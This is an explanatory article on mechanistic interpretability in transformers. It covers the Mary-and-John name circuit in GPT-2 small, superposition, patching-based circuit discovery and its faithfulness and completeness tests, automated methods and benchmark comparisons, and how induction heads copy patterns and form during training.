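# Circuits for simple algorithmic tasks in transformers, and how far they extend to longer procedures

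## What is a circuit in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and computes, at each position, which fragment is likely to come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that govern its computation, are set by training, so no person writes the procedure it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

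A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. The best-understood circuits do small tasks, such as copying a word, comparing two numbers or counting characters. Much of what people want to explain in language models involves longer procedures, such as proofs or searches through possibilities, in which each step depends on earlier results. Whether the methods that worked on small tasks extend to these procedures depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

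### One prompt through the model

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A leading space can change how a word is split, so " Ralph" may be one token while "Ralph" without the space becomes "R" and "alph". The prompt about Mary and John has fourteen tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and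 can have tens of thousands in a large one.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two parts. The attention part consists of 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions. The other part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position independently. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added there. Later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless another layer cancels it by adding its negative. This sum makes the analysis practical because a researcher can separate it into terms and measure how much each component contributed.

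After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (the second "to") by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one output token. Across 100,000 sentences like the one above, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other.

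### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two jobs, and the mathematics keeps them apart. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The sum runs over position $i$ and all earlier positions. $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. Of the head's weight matrices, only the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ affect this share, so they determine where the head attends. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head copies from there and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model that has only attention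 layers, record every head's attention shares, and run it again with those shares held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity comes from computing the attention shares.

The separation also causes mistakes that one can predict from the weights. Suppose one head in a model with a single attention layer raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's query and key determine how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Its value and output determine how attending to "keep" changes the prediction, regardless of which word attends to it. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

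With more layers, heads can use what earlier heads wrote. An earlier head's output can enter a later head through its query or its key, and so change where the later head looks, or through its value, and so change what it copies. The prompt about Mary and John shows this at work. Wang and colleagues describe three main groups of heads:

- At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
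- At the final "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) look at the second "John", pick up the signal and write it into the stream at "to".
- Also at "to", name mover heads look back over the names and copy the one they attend to. Their queries now contain the signal about John, which steers them away from both Johns, so they copy "Mary".

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes, but it doesn't explain what the MLPs do. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues disabled any single MLP after the first layer's, but it failed when they disabled all of those at once. Leaving the MLPs unexplained was typical of early work on attention. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their own work.

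### Features and superposition

The circuits programme began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim.

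A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that represents an identifiable property of the input. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves of a particular orientation, and the weights that feed them follow the shape of the curve. *Zoom In* defines the nodes of a circuit as features. Wang and colleagues use a coarser definition, in which the nodes are whole components such as attention heads. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines the optimal circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour when all the others are disabled. The circuits researchers find meet that standard only approximately.

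The term "feature" is common, but its definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They used the last, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

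Neurons often don't correspond to individual features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight in the circuit diagram stands for 25 possible connections. They also found that the next layer spread the signal from a clean car detector over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, and they called this superposition. More generally, superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons (or, in the residual stream, dimensions) by letting the features overlap.

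Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the two features opposite. A ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero, removes the errors of −0.81 but leaves those of 0.31. The interference does little harm when two features are seldom active together, but the harm grows quickly when they often are. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features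 needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features.

The residual stream is an obvious place to expect such crowding. Elhage and Nanda calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream carries results from about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. But the pentagon comes from a toy network, and the toy-model paper calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Researchers were still disputing this in 2026. Also, not every feature is a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry.

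### Why algorithmic tasks came first

*Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules for transforming inputs into outputs. A task is algorithmic if a short rule determines its correct answer. For example, finding the larger of two numbers is an algorithmic task, unlike writing a moving letter.

Simple algorithmic tasks make it easier to study how a network works. The experimenter can generate as many examples as needed, score every answer as clearly right or wrong, and change one part of the input at a time. Most importantly, the rule for solving the task suggests which intermediate quantities to look for. A model that counts characters should hold a running count somewhere, so the experimenter can calculate the true count for every input and search the activations for a match. There is no comparable list of quantities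 for a task like judging the tone of a poem. Also, when a small model is trained on only one task, no other task uses the same neurons.

However, knowing the rule for a task does not guarantee knowing how a model carries it out. Eberle and colleagues describe work on modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face) in which small networks represented numbers as points on circles and combined them with trigonometric operations, a method a programmer would be unlikely to try first. Experimenters can use the rule to determine the correct answer and suggest some possible intermediate steps, but they still need evidence of which steps the model uses.

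### Four grades of explanation

Papers use the word "circuit" for findings of very different strength. We can distinguish four levels of strength, and the heads that supply "Mary" illustrate most of them.

The weakest finding is that researchers have *located* the components that matter. They disable a component (ablation) or replace its output with the output it gives on another input (activation patching), and see whether the answer changes. Using a refinement of patching, Wang and colleagues found three heads, in the tenth and eleventh layers, that push the answer most strongly and directly towards the right name. Locating these heads does not by itself show what they do.

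A component's role is *described* when someone has proposed what it computes. On average, the three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, which suggests that they find that name and copy it. This is plausible, but an attention pattern only shows which tokens a head reads from, not how it uses the information.

A role is *causally tested* when an intervention targeting that role has the effect the description predicts. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied the value and output matrices of one of the three heads as if it had attended only to that name, and examined the resulting logits. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the signal that these heads' queries receive from the S-inhibition heads with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. This reduced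 the right name's lead over the wrong one, as expected if the signal directs the heads' attention away from the wrong name.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers have used interventions to show that a component matters without identifying what it computes, and that they need evidence about the roles of single components before making claims about how the parts work together. A circuit is fully traced when tests have confirmed the role of every part and connection, so that its behaviour on new inputs can be predicted. The Mary-and-John circuit is not fully traced, because its MLPs remain unexplained and Wang and colleagues report that it failed their hardest checks.

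The strongest grade is behaviour *derived from the weights*, where the researcher can work out what the model will do without running it. Olah and colleagues came close with the curve detectors. They read an algorithm off the weights, set all the weights of a replacement by hand to implement it, and got units that closely mimicked the originals. Elhage and Nanda's group reached this grade for whole transformers with one attention layer, which they could rewrite exactly as tables of effects between tokens. A single table has about 2.5 billion entries. The group compared the result to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. A complete derivation can therefore still lack the short summary that most people want from an explanation.

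### Dependent steps

A dependent step is one that needs the result of an earlier step before it can start. In a single forward pass, each dependent step must happen later in the stack of layers than the step it relies on, because a component can read only what earlier components have written. The model's depth therefore limits how many dependent steps it can complete in sequence before it must output a token.

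A transformer can make some predictions without a chain of steps. For example, it can predict "Obama" after "Barack" through the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, which bypasses every layer. In the Mary-and-John task, the model must first detect the repeated name, then pass that information to the end of the sentence, and finally copy the remaining name. Whatever the names are, the same groups of heads carry out these steps in the same order, at positions determined by the sentence pattern.

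Finding the shortest route through a road network is a different kind of task. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, always extends the search from the unprocessed town closest to the start, and which town that is depends on the distances computed so far. Changing one road may change which town is processed at the fourth step, and therefore which part of the prompt is needed. A transformer that followed such a method would need heads that attend to positions determined by the results of earlier steps.

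When Wang and colleagues disabled a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences built on the same template, so that each position kept its grammatical role. When a model performs a search, no template guarantees that the fourth step happens at the same position in every input, so averaging by position would mix different steps. The number of possible routes also rises steeply as the chain of heads gets longer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head could pass a result to another in a later layer, and 380,160 chains of three.

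## How is a circuit found and tested?

The search for a circuit usually starts with a pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues paired the sentence about Mary and John with one that follows the same template but uses three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, the second sentence has no single right answer. Researchers compare the model's activations on the two prompts to get a first hint of where the model handles the repeated name.

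*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow common to most circuit studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads or single neurons) and patch repeatedly to remove the parts that aren't needed for the behaviour.

### From two prompts to a subgraph

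The metric in the Mary-and-John study is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A component that only makes names in general more likely to come next raises both logits equally, so the difference doesn't change. The metric therefore identifies components that favour one of the two names over the other. Measuring only the probability of "Mary" would also pick up components that make any name more likely.

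The next step is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the contrast prompt and saves every head's output, then runs it on the original prompt, replacing one head's output with the saved one. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the head was supplying something the answer depends on. Repeating this for each of the 144 heads lets the researcher rank them by how much the lead shrinks.

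A ranking doesn't show how the heads connect. Patching one head changes everything downstream of it, so a large effect may go directly from the head to the logits or pass through several later heads. Path patching separates these cases. Wang and colleagues overwrote a head's output only on its direct route to a chosen receiver and held the other heads at their original outputs so the change couldn't reach the receiver through them. They then let everything after the receiver run normally.

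Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. With the logits as the receiver, patching the three name movers sharply lowered the correct name's lead, while patching two other heads raised it. These two "negative name movers" lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, the four S-inhibition heads stood out. With the values of those four heads as the receiver, four heads at the second "John" stood out, and the researchers continued the search into the early layers.

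To test the resulting circuit of 26 heads, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. They left the MLPs in place. The average lead of the right name fell from 3.56 to 3.10.

### Faithfulness with numbers

Whether 3.10 is a good result depends on what the model scores with nothing left in it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use a normalised form of faithfulness:

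$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the metric, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the full model's performance on the metric, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model.

If the emptied model gives both names the same logit, then $m(\varnothing) = 0$ and the circuit scores 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. If the researcher instead fills the ablated components with activations from a prompt in which Mary and John have swapped roles, the emptied model should give the wrong name the higher logit by the usual margin, so $m(\varnothing) = -3.56$. A circuit with the same lead of 3.10 then scores 6.66/7.12, or 0.94. In both cases the circuit falls 0.46 short of the full model's lead, so two papers can report different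 percentages for equally good circuits.

Scores can also exceed 1. If a researcher leaves out the negative name movers and the lead rises to 4.0, the score is 1.12 with an empty baseline of zero. The circuit then describes the model less accurately because it does the task better than the model.

### Sufficient, necessary, complete, minimal

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can do the task alone. To test whether a component is necessary, the researcher removes it from the otherwise intact model. This second test can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". They guess that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that disables random units and so favours models with redundant components.

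With spares around, a circuit can be sufficient and still leave out half of the mechanism. Imagine a model with two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which can produce the answer. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Write $F$ for the average lead. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should do the same damage to the circuit as to the full model $M$, so that

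$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. In the imaginary model, taking $K = C_1$ exposes the problem at once, because the circuit is now empty while the model still works.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The circuit clearly fails this test, but the cause is unclear because the subsets mixed heads from several classes and suggested no obvious missing piece.

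Minimality, conversely, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ noticeably changes the lead. This allows for backup heads, which matter only after the heads they back up are removed. Every head in the circuit met this requirement, though removing some of them changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value.

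A smaller version of the circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's lead, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Testing only faithfulness would therefore have favored the smaller circuit, even though it was the worse explanation. Removing heads at random or by class revealed its incompleteness much more easily than the full circuit's.

### What to put in place of a missing component

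All of these scores depend on what replaces an ablated output. Suppose a head has a baseline output of 3, and adds 2 when the right name is Mary or subtracts 2 when it is John, so it outputs 5 on a Mary prompt and 1 on a John prompt. On a Mary prompt, zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with 3, the average over equally many prompts of both kinds. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with 1, the output on a John prompt.

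Zeroing the head removes everything it contributes, including the constant 3 that later layers may have come to rely on. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason. Replacing the head's output with its mean removes only what varies across the prompts in the average, so the choice of prompts matters. Every Mary-and-John sentence repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still carry the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues removed that information by averaging over the sentences with three unrelated names.

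Replacing a head's output with its value on a counterfactual prompt tests whether the head carries the difference between the two prompts. The head really produces that value on some input, whereas zeros and averages can put the model in a state that no prompt would cause. However, the contrast between the prompts largely defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the second prompt swaps one name for a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is narrower than how it produces the right name.

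### Automating the search

Patching by hand takes weeks, and the number of connections grows quickly with model size. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

1. Start with the full graph and a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go to the output node and take one of its incoming edges. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the contrast prompt.
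3. Measure how much further the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
4. If the extra movement is less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then for each earlier node, back to the input.

On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, though, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small, and it missed them at any threshold when Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence. Whether ACDC keeps an edge also depends on which edges it has already deleted, and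 in one experiment, testing the edges in a different order changed the result.

ACDC tests each edge with a separate run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus, called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{contrast}} - a_u^{\text{original}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{v}\, m$$

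The first factor is the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts. The second is the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input on the original prompt, which measures how fast the metric responds to small changes in that input. Their product estimates how far patching the edge would move the metric. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give every component's output, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges. The researcher then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

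The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, and it can be badly wrong when the relationship isn't linear. Suppose the metric rises linearly from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. If the activation is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, patching would lower the metric by 1. But the gradient at the original activation is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Syed and colleagues note the same problem with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the unmodified model, so they used task-specific metrics instead.

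Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five evenly spaced points, at activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients in this example are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the estimated drop is also 0.8, which is close to the true one. The method needs more passes, a few per prompt pair, but that number still doesn't depend on how many edges there are.

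The third family of methods learns a pruning mask. Every component or edge gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 passes on the original activation, 0 passes on the contrast activation, and values in between blend the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, rewarding closeness to the full model's output and penalising keeping too many components or edges. The researcher then rounds each number to 0 or 1. A mask takes account of how edges act in combination, which attribution scores ignore. But an optimiser this flexible may find a subnetwork that can do the task but that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues ran such methods on control networks that had lost their trained ability and found that learned masks still made some progress on the task, most of all with zero ablation. This was a warning sign that critics of pruning have since emphasised more strongly.

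### How the methods compare

Until 2025, most papers tested new methods with their own tasks and metrics. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardized the models, tasks and contrast prompts, and kept a private test set. Its tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic with one- and two-digit numbers, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

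Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. Their circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and the line at 1, so lower is better. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit for the name task, so that they could check the edges directly. The score for this check, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

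| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
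| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

The blanks are cases that needed too much compute to run. Integrated gradients did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than the attribution methods on Qwen and on the known circuit, even though it measures what they only estimate. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching needs more compute, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of cutting one edge at a time may be a poor guide to the effect of cutting thousands together. The second would be a problem for any method that scores edges separately.

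Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported eight further methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several methods, including a learned mask that started from attribution scores. Another dropped edges whose scores did not keep a consistent sign across samples of prompts. This gave distances of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen on the name task, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where plain edge attribution patching did better, at 0.09.

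The averaged scores did best on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, with 2.43 on the name task for GPT-2. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits had, on average, more than twice the model's own lead. That makes them useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but not for describing what the model does. The best distances on the name task are now too close to zero to distinguish the methods much, but results on the science questions still differ between methods.

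### Searching without a contrast prompt

Most of these methods need a contrast prompt that differs from the original in the relevant respect but otherwise matches it in length, form and tokens. Such a prompt is easy to write when only a name has to change, but much harder to write for a multi-step problem, and different contrast prompts can yield different circuits. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search with paraphrases instead, using a method they call spectral circuit analysis.

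One method scores attention heads using the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. It computes this gradient for 100 examples of a task with five paraphrases each, then averages over the paraphrases, which cancels much of the effect of wording. For each layer, and separately for attention and MLPs, it stacks the 100 averages and applies singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation, keeping enough to cover 95% of it. A head's score is its share in these directions multiplied by a measure of how consistently the gradients in its layer point the same way.

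On GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-scoring heads for the name task are all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did equally well, so the method's advantage is in the preparation rather than the result. The method ranks heads and MLP matrices but doesn't trace the connections between them. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on two models of about 160 million parameters or fewer, and they still used pairs of clean and corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings.

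In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) also avoid gradients, tracing credit for the answer backwards through a single forward pass. On GPT-2 small, they recovered the three main connections between groups of heads in the name circuit, including whether each ran through a query, key or value. Such a trace takes little compute, but confirming that the credited parts cause the answer requires an intervention.

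### Testing the algorithm

A list of heads, even one with a high faithfulness score, is only a claim about where the computation happens. To test a description of what the heads compute, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which replaces one intermediate result with its value from another input, and check whether the model gives the answer the description predicts.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with addition. The hypothesis is that the model computes a carry, as people do on paper. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 = 42 and 0 in 30 + 47 = 77. If some part of the residual stream holds the carry, then copying that part from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Copying the whole answer would produce 77, and merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce 32. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model's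 output matches the prediction.

Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the right part of the vector. This method learns directions that make the swaps work on training examples. The carry swaps succeeded 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers had already excluded problems the model gets wrong, so its ordinary mistakes don't explain the other 35%. Either the search missed part of the carry, or the model often adds in a way that involves no single carry. On the easier science questions, swapping the position of the right option gave the predicted output 84% of the time in the same model.

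Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the heads that signal the repeated "John" and found that they mostly pass on the position where the name first occurred, rather than the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the name stood elsewhere, the lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

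Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends this idea to a whole hypothesis. For each component, the researcher writes down which properties of the input matter to it. If a head supposedly depends only on where the repeated name first appears, the researcher replaces its activation with one from a random sentence whose repeated name first appears in the same position. Components that supposedly play no part get activations from any sentence. The researcher makes these replacements throughout the model, and if the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. But a vague hypothesis can pass too easily. If the researcher claims that a head depends on every detail of the input, only an activation from the same input can replace the original, so the test can't show that the claim is wrong.

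A good description of a circuit should also predict the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example. Over many such passages, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

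### Models with a known program

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a trained model, which weakens all of these tests. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against circuits that people had found by hand, which they warn probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. One way around this is to build a transformer from a program, so that the correct circuit is known in advance.

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A program can select positions and average over them, as an attention head does, or apply a function at each position, as an MLP does. Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so the true circuit of the compiled model is known. For example, one program computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the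 output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. In the compiled model, an MLP can mark each "x" with a 1, and a head that attends equally to all positions so far averages the marks.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this model and one that reverses a list. It recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold with zero ablation, but did poorly on both with contrast activations. This is probably because some edges carry information that is the same on both prompts, such as token positions, so swapping it has no effect even though the program depends on it.

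Researchers can use a compiled model to test whether a method finds a circuit known to be there, but not whether the method works with the complications that training adds. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so features don't overlap, and the compiled model has no backup heads and no other tasks competing for the same weights. The benchmark's model with a known circuit is closer to an ordinary language model because its weights were learned. But Mueller and colleagues chose the circuit first and trained the model to fit it, while an ordinary language model may not contain a compact circuit at all.

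## How does a transformer copy?

An attention head copies a token when its value and output matrices pass on the token's identity in a form that raises the same token's logit. Many heads can do this, but choosing which token to copy is harder and often depends on the output of earlier heads. Researchers have studied two copying circuits in particular detail. One continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and the other chooses between two names.

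### Continuing a pattern

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, B is a reasonable prediction when A appears again. The rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs apply this rule using two attention heads, and named the second the induction head.

Take the text A, B, C, A, where the rule predicts B after position 4.

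1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes a copy of that earlier token into the stream. Let $e_A$ be the embedding of A, and let $P$ be this head's product $W_O W_V$. The stream now holds $e_B + Pe_A$ at position 2, $e_C + Pe_B$ at position 3 and $e_A + Pe_C$ at position 4, so each position carries a record of its predecessor.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 compares the current token, A, with these records. Its attention score for position $j$ is $e_A^T\, W_Q^T W_K P\, e_{t_{j-1}}$, where $t_{j-1}$ is the token before position $j$. Training has made this score high when the two tokens are the same, so the head attends to position 2, whose predecessor was A.
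3. The induction head's own value and output matrices read $e_B$ at position 2 and write a copy of it at position 4, which raises the logit of B.

If the score is 6 for a match and 0 elsewhere, the softmax gives position 2 about 99% of the attention.

The crucial product is $W_Q^T W_K P$, which connects the first head's output to the second head's key, a connection known as K-composition. The match does not depend on which token B is, so the head can find B whatever it is.

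A single layer can't do this in the standard design, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them has added to it. The key at position 2 would then depend only on B and its position, not on A. A one-layer model can still learn particular combinations, such as "keep … in mind", but it can't apply the rule to arbitrary tokens.

An induction head can be built in at least one other way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also uses pointer arithmetic. An earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The earlier head's result enters through the induction head's query instead of its key, but the two heads still have to be in different layers.

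### How induction heads form

In large models the weights are too complicated to check for this mechanism directly, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise the attended token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by using word combinations learned in training.

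Their larger claim concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read to predict later tokens better. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump.

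The changes in individual predictions fit this account. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues tested whether the timing was a coincidence by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the previous position's key. This change allows a single layer to form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

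Removing heads gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, it also reduced in-context learning greatly, but Olsson and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that induction heads supply most of it, since MLPs and heads may interact. They did not run such ablations on their full-scale models and relied mainly on the shared timing, sometimes with only 15 snapshots of training. They acknowledge that the sudden change may be the point at which models learn to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

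Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did more than literal copying. One head that passed the random-token test also worked on translated text, where it attended from the current word to the word in the original sentence whose translation should come next. Another attended to earlier examples of the same abstract pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on correct ones. These examples make it plausible that induction heads matter in large models, but they can't show how much of in-context learning depends on those heads.

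Later studies of small models support the link between induction heads and sudden improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a sharp fall in loss as the heads form. Afterwards, cutting the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, as expected if those heads work by passing information to the second layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal model to 19 parameters. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head, and training only those three produced almost the same learning curve.

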